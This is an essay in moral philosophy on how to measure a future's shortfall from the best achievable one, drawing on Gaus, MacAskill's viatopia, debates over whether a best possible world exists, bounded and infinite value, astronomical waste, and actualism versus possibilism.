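The country with two reforms has more of the ideal's features than the country with one, but it is worse off. A government that adopts a reform only if it improves things will stop after one, because the second would make things worse. It will stay at half the achievable value unless it knows that all three reforms work well together.

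Even if it knows this, going further is a gamble. If p is the chance that it can pass the third reform after the second, going further has an expected value of 10p + 3(1 − p), which is more than 5 if p is above 2/7, or about 29 per cent.

The threshold falls if the government can undo its mistakes. Suppose the second reform has an expiry date, and the country gets back to 5 in half of the cases where the third reform fails to pass. Failure is then worth 4 on average, so p only has to be above about 17 per cent. Doubts about the ideal raise the threshold. If the three reforms together are equally likely to be worth 4 or 10, and the second has no expiry date, p has to be above 50 per cent.

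In *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016), the political philosopher Gerald Gaus imagines a landscape in which similar societies lie close together and height represents how just each one is. If the landscape is a single smooth hill, reformers don't need to know where the top is, because every uphill path leads there. If it is so rugged that the heights of neighbouring societies are unrelated, moving closer to the ideal does not reliably make a society more just. An ideal can be a useful guide only between these extremes.

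The ground becomes rugged when the features of a society interact, as the three hospital reforms do. If a society can have or lack each of 20 features, there are about a million possible societies. A society is a local peak if it is higher than the 20 societies that differ from it in one feature. If the heights of the societies are unrelated, each has a one in 21 chance of being a local peak. There would be about 50,000 local peaks, and a reformer who changed one feature at a time could get stuck on any of them.

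Gaus thinks we know much more about societies close to our own than about distant ones, because we have more evidence of how their institutions would work. Sometimes the nearest improvement lies in a different direction from the supposed ideal. We then face what he calls "the Choice", between taking an improvement we are fairly sure of and giving it up to move towards an ideal we understand much less well. Gaus considers it a kind of tyranny if an ideal keeps leading people to give up improvements they could have had.

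Prediction is one of the main difficulties. Gaus later drew on Philip Tetlock's research on forecasting, in which even the most talented forecasters did little better than chance when predicting much more than ten years ahead. Karl Popper had argued decades earlier that our aim may also change as we pursue it, so the steps already taken may lead away from the new aim.

These are good reasons to distrust detailed plans for a distant ideal, but they don't show that we should always take the nearest improvement. The government in the hospital example is only two reforms away from the ideal and may have good evidence of how the reforms would interact. If all the reforms helped independently, it could adopt them in any order without knowing anything about the ideal. Knowing only how valuable the ideal would be can help too. A country at 5 has more reason to pay for experiments if it believes that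 100 is possible somewhere than if it believes the limit is 5.1.

### Viatopia

MacAskill's concept of viatopia is meant for people who think a much better future is possible but don't know what it would be like. In *Introducing Better Futures*, he describes it as a state of the world in which society can guide itself towards near-best outcomes, whatever they may be. *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (MacAskill, 2026) compares this goal with two alternatives for a society with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in every domain.

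One alternative is utopianism, which means working out what an ideal society would be like and aiming for it. MacAskill thinks its record is bad, since many of the utopias people have imagined now look dystopian. The other is protopianism, which means solving the most urgent problems one at a time. He compares it to a hill-climbing algorithm, which takes whatever small steps lead upwards. He doubts this is enough when many huge problems arrive together, because we can't use it to decide whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to gain wisdom and security.

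Viatopia is a state that a society would pass through on the way to another. MacAskill compares society to a teenager who doesn't know what to do in life but knows that a good education will keep options open. He suggests that some things would help a society whatever future its people want. His provisional list includes material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and very low catastrophic risk. He adds conditions that would help a society choose its direction, such as keeping many futures possible and letting better arguments win over time.

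In a footnote, he defines a viatopia more precisely as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. He expects a surviving future to achieve 5 to 10 per cent of the best feasible value, so a viatopia would be at least five to ten times as good as that.

This definition includes some societies that don't fit MacAskill's description. A society with a 50% chance of extinction and a 50% chance of the best feasible future would qualify, even though its catastrophic risk is enormous. So would a society that is certain to get exactly half of the best feasible value, even though it has no chance of a near-best future. For people who reject numerical values, MacAskill suggests another definition, which requires a very high probability of a near-best outcome and a very low probability of an astronomically bad one. This seems closer to what he has in mind,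 since neither society would qualify.

The numerical definition needs the ceiling's value but no description of the best future. To recognise a viatopia, however, we have to judge how well a society would steer towards a good future. When MacAskill posted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, several people doubted that we can do this. David Mathers asked why people who are bad at describing utopia should be any better at describing viatopia. MacAskill's analogies offer a partial answer. We can be fairly sure that avoiding a nuclear war would help almost any society, even if we can't agree on what the best one would be.

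The conditions for good steering are harder to agree on. Wei Dai, another commenter, pointed out that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better, and that most people seem to lack the ability or the philosophical tradition to reflect well on their values. Wei Dai thinks solving this would take a breakthrough in understanding how to reason about philosophical questions, and the solution would have to convince everyone.

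A commenter, Simon, asked for cases in which protopians and viatopians would act differently, since protopians also want things like abundance. The insurance subsidies may be such a case. A protopian solving the most urgent problem would probably introduce them, but a viatopian would have more reason to hesitate because the subsidies might close off universal coverage.

MacAskill intended the essay to be the first in a series and promised to discuss later what a viatopia would look like in practice. In an interview recorded in February 2026, *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, he discussed how to steer towards a good future without making errors permanent before anyone notices them. Forethought's *William MacAskill* page lists five articles by him from 23 February to 24 April 2026, including one on AI character and one on moral public goods, but none has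 "viatopia" in its title.

### The ship and the island

*No Easy Eutopia* opens by comparing humanity's search for a near-best future to an expedition sailing to an island. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, a commenter named Rafael objected, preferring to think of society as a ship drifting through better and worse regions of the sea. On this view, the priority is to improve the ship until it reliably moves towards better regions.

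Rafael accepted that near-best futures are a narrow target and that a society that only improves present conditions will probably never reach one. But Moorhouse and MacAskill also think that people who aim for a near-best future will probably miss it. Both strategies are then likely to fail to reach one, but improving present conditions at least makes things better along the way. Rafael asked whether the case for aiming at a near-best future depends on a small chance of an enormous gain.

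Even if both strategies would probably fail, one can still be better than the other. Suppose that improving the ship would certainly lead to a future worth 0.12, while aiming for the island would lead to one worth 0.9 if it succeeds and 0.02 if it fails. Aiming for the island has the higher expected value if its chance of success is above about 11 per cent. If failure were worth 0.1 instead, any chance above 2.5 per cent would be enough, so the choice depends heavily on how good the future would be if the ship missed the island.

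Moorhouse agreed that the island image was misleading in some ways. We can ask how well things are going on board before the ship arrives or after it misses the island, and the value of the expedition may depend on the course it took. He also found it fairly plausible that the strategy with the best chance of a great future could be worse in expectation than others, as with concentrating power in a few people and hoping they make the right decisions.

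Moorhouse said that *Better Futures* doesn't recommend maximising the chance of a great future at any cost. It suggests that asking whether an action makes great futures more likely is usually a good way to approximate the choice with the highest expected value. If that choice were a long shot at a great future that would otherwise lead to a mediocre or bad one, he would sympathise with people who thought it wrong to choose it.

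He hopes that, in practice, aiming for great futures and improving on the default ones will involve similar actions, and he notes that concentrated power looks bad for both. Rafael replied by recommending Gaus's account of the Choice, in which a society can't move towards the nearest peak without moving away from the highest one.

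## What if there is no best future?

Gaus's landscape of possible societies has a highest peak, even if nobody can find it. But every possible future might have a better one, in which case none would be best. Philosophers of religion have long argued about whether the same is true of possible worlds, because they wanted to know which world a perfect God would create.

### Is falling short a fault?

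Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz held in his *Theodicy* (1710) that God chose the best of all possible worlds. He thought God would have created nothing if no world had been best, because God never acts without a sufficient reason (*God's problem of multiple choice*, 2005). Adams (1972), in *Must God Create the Best?*, replies that creating nothing would also have been a poor choice, because an empty universe is worse than some of the worlds God could have created.

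Adams sees no good reason to believe that there is a best world. If there is none, he thinks it unreasonable to blame God for creating a world that could have been better. He also argues that even if a best world exists, God could create a lesser one without wronging anyone. Suppose that everyone in the lesser world has a life worth living, that none of them would exist in the best world, and that none would be happier in any other world. Then they have no complaint, and neither do the people of the best world, who never exist.

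So a future could lose 90 per cent of the achievable value without anyone having a grievance. Adams accepts that act utilitarians, who hold that people must always bring about the best outcome they can, would disagree.

Rowe (2002), in *Can God be Free?*, sets duty aside and asks how good the creator is. Rowe argues that if a being creates a world when it could have created a better one, a morally better being is possible. So if for every world there is a better one, no perfect being can have created any of them.

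Howard-Snyder and Howard-Snyder (1994), in *How an Unsurpassable Being Can Create a Surpassable World*, try to show that this is a mistake. They imagine an all-powerful being called Jove, who faces an endless series of better and better worlds. He discards unacceptable worlds, such as those where some lives aren't worth living, and numbers the rest from 1 upwards. A machine then picks number 777 at random, and Jove creates it. Another being, Thor, creates number 888 because it is better than 777. But if Thor rejects every world that has a better one, he must also reject 888, then 999, and so on, and will end up creating nothing, which would be far worse than using the machine.

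Rowe answered that Thor has higher standards than Jove, since he won't settle for anything below 888. In *The Real Problem of No Best World* (1996), Howard-Snyder and Howard-Snyder replied that Thor needs a reason to stop at 888 that isn't also a reason to prefer 889. A rule against pointless suffering would qualify, but they doubted that there are infinitely many such rules, each stricter than the last. Kraay (2005) examined three published replies to Rowe, including theirs, and found none of them decisive, though he thought Rowe's argument needed more defence too.

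Their argument seems right that if every option has a better one, "you could have done better" can't be an objection to any particular choice, because it is true whatever anyone does. But the argument seems to excuse too much. It implies that Jove is no more to blame for creating world number 1 than for creating number 777, and most people would think a creator chose badly if he created number 1 when he could have created number 777 with the same effort.

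### No ceiling, or a ceiling that nobody reaches

Suppose that humanity's possible futures form an endless list, each better than the one before. Whether we can measure a shortfall then depends on how far apart the futures are in value.

If the values of achievable futures run 1, 2, 3 and so on without end, with extinction at 0, no future can serve as the 100% baseline. A future worth 10 has a tenth of the value of one worth 100 and a thousandth of the value of one worth 10,000. We can still say that one future is twice as good as another, but we can't express either one's value as a fraction of the best.

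If the nth future instead has the value 1 − 1/n, the values are 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, getting as close to 1 as we like without reaching it. There is still no best future, but 1 is a ceiling, so we can measure each future's value as a fraction of it. A civilisation that reaches the hundredth future has 99 per cent of the ceiling value. It could always have done better, but only by less than one percentage point.

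The two lists rank the futures in the same order but rank gambles between them differently. On the first list, a 1 per cent chance of the thousandth future, with extinction otherwise, is worth 10, so it is better than getting the second future for certain. On the other list, the second future is worth 1/2, and no gamble with less than an even chance of a better future can match it.

No future on the list reaches the ceiling of 1, so reading a fraction as a gamble needs a small change. A future worth 0.9 is better than a 90 per cent chance of any future on the list, with extinction otherwise, but worse than the same gamble with a 90.1 per cent chance of any future beyond the 901st.

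### Infinite value

If humanity could achieve infinite value, any finite achievement would be "an exactly nil fraction" of what is possible (Sandberg and Manheim 2021, *What is the Upper Limit of Value?*). Common-sense utopia and a civilisation that used a billion galaxies perfectly would therefore both score zero.

The scale also breaks down because continuity fails. Continuity requires some gamble between the infinitely good future and extinction to be exactly as good as common-sense utopia. But a gamble with any chance of the infinitely good future, however small, is better than utopia, and without that chance the gamble is just certain extinction, which is worse.

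One solution is to let infinitely good futures differ in value. A footnote in Forethought's PDF of *No Easy Eutopia* points to hyperreal numbers, in which one infinite number can be twice another. An infinitely good future could then be worth half as much as the best one, though every future of finite value would still be worth less than any ordinary fraction of the best.

Someone who thinks all infinite futures are equally good could measure a plan by its chance of reaching one. If humanity's best available plan had a 10 per cent chance of infinite value and its actual plan had a 2 per cent chance, the actual plan would score one fifth as high. This restores a way to express value as a fraction of the best achievable, but it ignores how good the future would be if its value were finite.

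### Rival bests

There may also be several futures that no other future surpasses. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), Sen distinguishes an optimal option, which is at least as good as every alternative, from a maximal one, which has no better alternative. His example is Buridan's ass, which starves because it can't choose between two haystacks. If the ass can't rank the haystacks, neither is optimal, but both are maximal, and eating from either is better than starving.

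Suppose that a future's value depends on happiness and achievement, and that there is no fact about how to weigh them except that each deserves between a third and two thirds of the weight. Future A scores 10 for happiness and 2 for achievement, future B scores 2 and 10, and future C scores 5 and 5. Extinction scores 0 for both. One future is better than another only if it scores higher on every permitted weighting.

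| Weight on happiness | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C | C as a share of the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 4.7 | 7.3 | 5 | 68% |
| 1/2 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 83% |
| 2/3 | 7.3 | 4.7 | 5 | 68% |

A and B are both maximal, since each beats the other on some weighting. C is maximal too, because A doesn't beat it when achievement counts for more, and B doesn't beat it when happiness counts for more. But no weighting makes C the best. We can say only that it has between 68 and 83 per cent of the achievable value, so a future can be maximal and still lose at least a sixth of that value on every weighting.

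Sandberg and Manheim argue that incomparability doesn't undermine their conclusion that value is finite, because their reasoning applies separately to each way of completing the ranking. That seems correct, but different completions can give different fractions.

### When to stop

The philosopher John Pollock posed a puzzle about when to act if there is no best time. An immortal has a bottle of wine that gets better every year, forever. Whenever she thinks of opening it, waiting another year would be better. But if she always waits, she never drinks it, which is the worst result.

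A small risk in waiting can solve the puzzle. Suppose the wine is worth n after n years, but each year there is a 1 per cent chance that the bottle breaks. The expected value of waiting n years is then n × 0.99ⁿ, which is highest at 99 or 100 years. A civilisation that delays using its resources may also have a best time to use them if every year of waiting carries some risk. This solution fails if the wine improves fast enough. If its value doubled every year, waiting another year would always raise the expected value, despite the 1 per cent risk.

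Another answer is to satisfice, the economist Herbert Simon's word for choosing an option that is good enough without looking for the best. The immortal might decide that a wine worth 50 is good enough, and drink it in year 50. The demand that Howard-Snyder and Howard-Snyder make of Thor applies to her too, because she needs a reason to stop at 50 that isn't also a reason to wait for 51. She might say that nobody can taste any improvement after 50. That is a good reason, but it means that the wine's value to her has a ceiling.

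Ben Bradley makes a different objection in *Against Satisficing Consequentialism* (2006). If an outcome worth 50 is good enough and things are on course for 80, satisficing seems to let people lower the outcome to 50 for no reason.

These objections are about choice and matter less for measurement. A unit doesn't need the kind of justification that Thor's choice does. There is no deep reason for the length of the metre, which works because everyone uses the same one. We could set some good-enough future at 100 per cent and let better futures score higher. But then a score of 10 per cent would measure how far a future falls short of good enough, not how much achievable value humanity had lost.

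### Is attainable value finite?

Sandberg and Manheim argue that the value at stake in any decision is finite unless current physics is wrong in fairly fundamental ways. If the world economy grew at 2 per cent a year, it would be 10⁸⁶⁰ times its present size in 100,000 years. But light takes about that long to cross the Milky Way, so humanity can't draw on much more than one galaxy in that time. Suppose somebody could turn the galaxy's entire mass into people today, about 4 × 10⁴⁰ of them, and that each produced a million dollars of value a year. Sandberg and Manheim calculate that the total over 100,000 years would amount to a return of only about 0.08 per cent a year on everything humanity could invest now.

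Their argument about value in general has three physical premises. The accelerating expansion of space leaves only a finite region within reach. Eventually the universe will run down so far that nothing done today can affect it. And a given volume can hold only a limited amount of information, at most about 10⁶⁶ bits per cubic centimetre.

Humanity can therefore bring about only a finite number of distinguishable futures. If every pair of them can be compared, one must be best, or several must tie for best. This rules out both endless lists, since each requires infinitely many different futures. If some futures can't be compared, there is still at least one maximal future, but there may be no optimal one.

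A finite list could still contain a future of infinite value. Some people think, for example, that any number of human lives matters more than any number of bananas. Sandberg and Manheim reply that finite numbers can represent this preference in a finite universe. Suppose the universe can hold at most M of each of three goods, and that any amount of A outweighs any amount of B, which in turn outweighs any amount of C. If C counts for 1 and B for M + 1, no quantity of C can make up for losing one B. If A counts for (M + 1)², no combination of B and C can make up for losing one A. Their paper gives A's weight as M² + 1, which is too small. With that weight and M = 1, one A would be worth 2, while one B and one C together would be worth 3.

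These weights reproduce the person's choices between guaranteed outcomes, but not her choices between gambles. If she thinks A is infinitely better than C, she will prefer any chance of one A, however small, to a guaranteed C. Under the finite weights, the guaranteed C is better whenever the chance of A is smaller than 1 in (M + 1)².

So Sandberg and Manheim also need to show that some probabilities are too small to matter. They imagine Robert, who gives up a guaranteed dollar for a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of $100 billion. They argue that if Robert believes the prize is that unlikely, no bank statement or newspaper report could convince him he had won it, and that it is absurd to choose something he could never believe had happened. Sandberg and Manheim suggest that a probability is meaningless for decisions if the physical universe could not contain enough evidence to convince someone that the event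 had happened.

The example is weaker than the general principle. Any particular sequence of 333 coin tosses has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰⁰, yet anyone who watches the tosses and writes them down can be confident about which sequence came up. The official cut-off is far lower, at one over the number of possible quantum states of the visible universe, so the coin tosses aren't a counterexample to it. But someone could still ask why a chance should count for nothing merely because nobody could confirm the result.

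The most direct objection is that physics may be wrong. A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum thread *the upper limit of value* sees a greater than 0.1 per cent chance that physics allows infinities, which makes the expected value infinite. The commenter adds that 0.1 per cent is much too large to dismiss as people dismiss absurdly small probabilities.

Sandberg and Manheim accept that they can't refute this. They point out that new theories have tended to tighten the limits on what can happen, as relativity did when it replaced classical mechanics. They also question whether any chance of an infinite prize should be enough to dominate a decision. Someone might prefer a certain $100 to a single 60 per cent chance of $200, but take the gamble if it were offered many times, because luck evens out. Uncertainty about which physical laws are true isn't a repeated bet, so that reason for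 following expected value doesn't apply.

On the scale that Moorhouse and MacAskill use, however, a future's value is defined by which gambles on it are worth taking, so this second reply changes the value of the supposedly infinite future. If a 0.1 per cent chance of that future isn't better than a certain utopia, it is worth at most 1,000 times as much as the utopia. A person who accepts the reply has therefore adopted a bounded view.

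### Does a percentile help?

Moorhouse and MacAskill's unit point, the 99.99th percentile, avoids some of these problems. Even if the possible values are 1, 2, 3 and so on without end, one of them is at that percentile and can be set as 100 per cent. The choice of percentile is arbitrary, much like Thor's 888, but that is acceptable for a unit.

This definition doesn't help if several futures are unbeaten but can't be compared with each other, because we then can't rank all futures from worst to best. It also doesn't help if the chance of infinite value is more than one in 10,000, because the unit is then infinite and every finite future scores zero.

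Even if every future has a finite value, the average can be infinite. Jove's machine can't give every positive whole number the same chance, because the chances have to add up to one. Suppose instead that it tosses a fair coin until heads comes up, and picks the world whose number is the number of tosses. World k then has a probability of 2⁻ᵏ. If its value is 2ᵏ, each world adds 1 to the average, and since there are infinitely many worlds, the average is infinite.

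The chance of getting a world beyond number k is also 2⁻ᵏ. This first drops below one in 10,000 at k = 14, so the 99.99th percentile is 2¹⁴, or 16,384. But each world adds 2⁻ᵏ × 2ᵏ = 1 to the average, and there are infinitely many worlds, so the average is infinite. The expected fraction of value, which is the average divided by 16,384, is therefore infinite too. But half the time Jove gets a world worth 2, about 0.01 per cent of the unit. Any world he gets has a finite value, so he would always rather give it up for another turn of the machine, which brings back the puzzle of the wine.

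Physical limits don't remove the difficulty. Suppose that value can't exceed some maximum, and that any longer run of tosses simply gives the maximum.

| Highest possible value | Average value | Average as a share of the 99.99th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 2¹⁰⁰ | 101 | 0.6% |
| 2¹⁰⁰⁰ | 1,001 | 6% |
| 2²⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 20,001 | 122% |
| None | Infinite | Infinite |

The three finite cases differ only in futures that have less than a one in 10³⁰ chance of happening, yet the expected fraction ranges from under 1 per cent to more than 100 per cent. So even if Sandberg and Manheim are right that value is finite, that alone doesn't make the expected fraction usable.

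Taken literally, Moorhouse and MacAskill's wording gives every future above the percentile a value of 1. This would keep the expected fraction at 15/16,384, or about 0.09 per cent, but only by capping value.

The example is extreme because the chance of a future falls only as fast as its value rises. If each doubling of value made a future three times less likely, the average would be 4, the 99.99th percentile would be 512 and the expected fraction would be about 0.8 per cent. Nobody knows which pattern the real future follows, and finding out would require estimating the chances of extremely unlikely futures, which nobody can do.

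### What a limit on value costs

If value is bounded, every average is finite. Suppose an amount of good T has value T/(T + K), where K is the amount that gets halfway to the limit. If K is 2, Jove's machine has an average value of about 0.63, which is about 63 per cent of the value at its 99.99th percentile. If K is 100, the share is about 6 per cent. The fraction is defined in both cases, but it depends heavily on how soon extra good stops mattering. A limit also doesn't guarantee that a best future exists, since values may get ever closer to the limit without reaching it. Nor does it make rival futures comparable.

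Beckstead and Thomas describe the problem in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (2024). They consider a series of trades, each of which makes a prize vastly bigger but cuts the chance of winning it to 99.9% of what it was. Every trade looks worthwhile, but after 50,000 of them the prize is enormous and the chance of winning is less than one in 10²¹.

Beckstead and Thomas call someone reckless if she accepts every trade, and therefore the whole series, because she gives up a sure good for almost no chance of a larger one. Linear views are reckless, since they rank a tiny chance of a near-best future above a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Someone who accepts each trade but rejects the series has to give up transitivity. The remaining option is to refuse one of the trades, which Beckstead and Thomas call timid.

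Bounded views are timid. A civilisation with 999,999 times K has a value of 0.999999 out of a maximum of 1, so it should refuse any improvement, however vast, that adds more than a one in a million chance of extinction. People who adopt a bounded view to avoid recklessness may find this hard to accept when the improvement would multiply everything good about their civilisation by a trillion.

The limit also has to apply in both directions. If good futures can't be worth more than 1 but bad ones have no floor, a machine that produces worlds worth −2, −4, −8 and so on, with the same halving chances, has an average value of minus infinity. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider any meaningful floor implausible. In a world already close to the floor, further suffering would barely count, so a view that limits goods and bads separately could recommend adding any amount of misery to gain a little happiness.

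## Best from when, for whom and given what knowledge?

Even if a best future exists, the best achievable future is only the best of those that someone can still reach. The reachable futures change from year to year, no state or person can bring about all of them, and nobody knows for certain which choices lead to which future. To use "the best achievable future" as a baseline, we therefore have to specify the starting date, who is acting and what information they have.

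### Choosing a date

Suppose the best future open to humanity is worth 100, with extinction at 0. Then humanity makes a mistake, such as a treaty that permanently gives most of space to a few owners, and the best future still open is worth 40. Humanity ends up with a future worth 20. The shortfall is 80 per cent of the best future open before the mistake, but 50 per cent of the best future open after it.

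The two figures are consistent, because humanity kept 40 per cent of what was possible and then achieved half of that, which is 20 per cent of the original total. But measuring from the later date leaves out everything lost before it. If humanity had made perfect use of what remained, it would have scored 100 per cent from the later date despite having already lost 60 per cent of what was possible. If we set the date late enough, only one future is left and the measured shortfall is zero.

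It would be unfair to use an early date to blame people born after the mistake for missing 100, because they can't reach anything worth more than 40. The later date is better for judging what they did, and the earlier one for judging humanity's whole history.

The value lost to the mistake is also harder to measure than it looks. The mistake lowered the value of the best available future by 60. But suppose humanity tends to achieve only half of the value available to it. It would then have achieved 50 without the mistake and 20 with it, a loss of 30. Someone who puts the loss at 60 is assuming that humanity would otherwise have done everything right.

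### What delay costs

The best available future can also get worse simply because time passes. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) points out that stars are already burning fuel that an advanced civilisation could have used. He considers only the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes our own, which has about 10¹³ stars. He estimates that computers powered by one star could perform 10⁴² operations per second and that simulating a human mind takes about 10¹⁷ operations per second. The supercluster could then support about 10³⁸ minds at once. If each lives for about a century, about 10²⁹ potential lives are lost for every second of delay. Counting only biological people, with ten billion around each star, the loss is still more than ten trillion potential lives per second.

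Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more than speed, although these numbers seem to favour speed. Galaxies last for billions of years. If humanity could use the stars for one billion years, a delay of ten million years would lose 1 per cent of the total. So cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of at least ten million years.

Each year of delay reduces the achievable value by about one billionth, and the galaxies that become unreachable each year add even less to that loss. Moving the baseline from 2003 to 2026 would change it by about two parts in 100 million, unless humanity did something in those years that permanently closed off good futures. The EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* entry notes that people often use Bostrom's phrase for the loss from an expansion into space that fails or goes badly, although it originally referred to the loss from delay.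 The two losses differ so much in size that it helps to distinguish them.

Bostrom's comparison of speed and safety assumes that a life counts the same whenever it is lived. If value instead loses 1 per cent of its weight each year, a year's delay loses about 1 per cent of the total, and a percentage point of safety justifies only about one year of delay. Bostrom seems right to say that some discounting wouldn't change his conclusion that the waste is an enormous loss, but even a small constant discount rate changes how much delay we should accept.

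The comparison also depends on whose lives count. Some utilitarians think our obligations are mainly to people who exist now or will come to exist, so we wrong no one by not creating them. If people alive today can't expect to benefit from settling space, Bostrom says, extinction is bad on this view because it shortens each of their lives by perhaps 40 years, a disaster on roughly the scale of world poverty or disease. But he thinks there is at least a 1 per cent chance that some of them will live long enough to benefit. Delaying settlement by a century could then make them lose nearly everything they might have gained, whereas on the view that adds up all lives, the delay loses about a ten-millionth of the total.

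### Whose best?

Humanity acting together could do far more than any one state. Suppose humanity is heading for a future worth 6 but could achieve one worth 100 if it cooperated fully. If a state acting alone does everything it can and raises the value to 7, the future still falls 93 per cent short of what humanity could have achieved.

We can't explain humanity's shortfall by measuring each agent against its own best and adding up the results. Cariani's *Consequence and Contrast in Deontic Semantics* quotes a case of Frank Jackson's that shows why. Attila and Genghis are driving their chariots at each other. They will collide if neither swerves and miss if just one does. Neither wants to look like a coward, so neither swerves, though if either had, the other would have kept going. Each would therefore have done better to swerve, but if both had, they would have collided even harder.

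Suppose that missing each other is worth 10, the ordinary collision 4 and the worse one 0. Attila and Genghis have the ordinary collision, so they get 4. Either could have got 10 by swerving alone, so each fell short by 6. Their individual shortfalls add up to 12, but together they lost only 6. Adding individual shortfalls can also understate the joint loss. Neither of Estlund's two golfing doctors has a shortfall of his own, though together they could have saved the patient.

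### The professor who won't write

One person can also fail to coordinate their own actions over time. Estlund's example of a professor who ought to accept a book review and write it comes from Jackson and Pargetter's *Oughts, options, and actualism* (1986). Professor Procrastinate is the best person to review a book and has time to do it. If he accepts, however, he will keep putting it off and the book will go unreviewed. If he declines, someone less qualified will write the review. Suppose that accepting and writing is worth 10, declining 5, and accepting without writing 0.

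The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) sets out the two main views of such cases. According to possibilism, the professor ought to accept, because accepting is part of the best course of action he could take. According to actualism, he ought to decline, because declining would actually lead to a better outcome than accepting. A professor who declines therefore scores differently against a possibilist baseline than against an actualist one.

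| What the professor does | Value | Share of the best he could do (10) | Share of the best he would do (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declines | 5 | 50% | 100% |
| Accepts and doesn't write | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The case for lowering the baseline is that ignoring his failure can lead to terrible advice. In one version in the encyclopedia, a student will die if the professor agrees to review the student's paper and then doesn't do it. Possibilism still implies that he ought to agree. The philosopher Christopher Woodard gives a non-moral example. Smith would enjoy a trip, but she is afraid of flying and wouldn't board the plane if she bought a ticket, so few people would tell her to buy one.

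Possibilists reply that the professor has two kinds of obligation. He ought to accept and write the review, and given that he isn't going to write it, he ought to decline. That answers the objection about advice and lets us use both baselines, provided we say which one each percentage refers to.

The argument against lowering the baseline is that people could then improve their scores by being unreliable. In an example from the encyclopedia, a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today, though he could easily kill nobody on either day. Actualism implies that he ought to kill one person today. If he does, he matches the actualist baseline exactly, even though most people would say he fell short by one life.

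Jackson and Pargetter were actualists, but they accepted both answers about the professor. He ought to decline if the options are to accept or decline, but he ought to accept and write if the options are whole courses of action. He can't follow both prescriptions, but he can avoid doing wrong. If he did accept and write, it would be false that he wouldn't write after accepting, so he would never have been obliged to decline. On this approach, we have to say which options we are comparing before we can say which is best.

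The question is less disputed for the other people involved. An editor who knows that the professor won't write can achieve at most 5, by asking someone else. She has to treat his failure as a fact, like a printing delay. The encyclopedia quotes the philosopher Fred Feldman's example of a contrary child who always does the opposite of what he is told. If hundreds of lives depend on the child turning right, we should tell him to turn left. A charity or a government can likewise take other people's predictable failures as given when it works out the best it can achieve. If we are measuring the best that humanity as a whole can achieve, though, there are no other people whose failures we can take as given, so humanity is in the professor's position.

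If we lower humanity's baseline for its predictable failures, we need to decide which failures to include. If we took everything that people will do as given, including what they choose today, only one future would be possible and it would be the best one. Some philosophers, called securitists, would take as given only what an agent can't control at present. Suppose the professor could sign a contract today with a penalty that would make him write, and that the contract lowers the value of the result from 10 to 9. He can still prevent his failure, so the best he can secure now is 9, compared with 5 if no such contract is available. A government that expects its successors to break a promise is in a similar position, and may be able to pass a law that is hard to repeal.

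According to the encyclopedia, people on both sides usually write as if there were a fact about what the professor would do. Defenders of *probabilism*, a more recent proposal, try to settle the dispute without assuming this, because they want to allow for the view that freedom requires an open future. If there is only a chance p that he would write, accepting is worth 10p on average, which is better than declining if p is above a half.

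A possibilist baseline can also hide a loss. In a case by the philosophers Travis Timmerman and Philip Swenson, Apathetic Andy can spend tonight playing video games or reading the ethicist Peter Singer. If he reads, he will give money to charity tomorrow. If he plays, he won't, though he still could. Possibilism permits the games, because playing tonight and giving tomorrow is as good as anything else he could do. The best he could do is therefore the same after an evening of games, even though he will no longer give. Likewise, a country that lets its courts decay may leave every good future possible while making most of them much less likely.

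### The best choice and the best result

Andy and the professor know which course would be best. Jackson (1991), in *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection*, introduced a case about a doctor, Jill, who doesn't. She has three drugs for her patient John's skin complaint. Drug A will relieve it without curing it completely. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill him, but she can't tell which is which.

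Suppose that a complete cure is worth 100, relief 90 and death 0, and that B happens to be the cure. B is then the best choice given the facts. On Jill's evidence, B and C are each worth 50 on average and A is worth 90, so she should choose A, even though she knows for certain that A is not the best choice given the facts.

*Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals* (Hájek 2024) gives a standard statement of objective consequentialism, that a morally right action is one that has the best consequences. By that standard, Jill does wrong if she gives John drug A. It is easier to say, as Cariani does of such cases in general, that "ought" has two readings, one relative to a person's information and the other relative to the facts. Jill's choice falls 10 per cent short relative to the facts, but not at all relative to her information.

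Knowing which drug is the cure would be worth the missing 10 to Jill. If she could run a test that cost less than that, she should run it and then give John the right drug. So when a future falls short of the best by the facts, the shortfall may come partly from ignorance that people could have reduced and partly from ignorance that they couldn't. A baseline relative to what people know at the start leaves out both parts.

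Feldman doubts that a baseline relative to the evidence is easier to apply. Critics complain that utilitarianism is impractical because nobody can tell which act will have the best results, and many utilitarians respond by telling people to maximise expected value instead. Feldman argues that this doesn't answer the complaint, because someone who can't predict the result of an act is hardly more able to list every possible result of every act open to her, with a probability and a value for each.

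Computer scientists have a way to measure the loss from not knowing the future. An online algorithm has to make each decision before it receives the rest of its input. The usual example is a skier who can rent skis for 1 a day or buy them for 10, and who doesn't know how long the season will last. With hindsight, she should buy on the first day if there are at least ten days of skiing, and otherwise rent. If she rents for nine days and buys on the tenth, she pays 19 in any season of ten days or more, while the best choice in hindsight costs 10.

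A rule's competitive ratio is its cost divided by the hindsight cost in the worst case. Her rule of buying on the tenth day has a ratio of 1.9, which is lower than that of any other fixed day. If she planned to buy on the ninth day, a nine-day season would cost her 18 instead of 9, a ratio of 2. If she waited until the eleventh, she could pay 20 instead of 10, which is also a ratio of 2. So a skier who pays almost twice the hindsight cost may have followed the best rule available. Similarly, a future with half the value that perfect foresight could have secured might involve no mistake.

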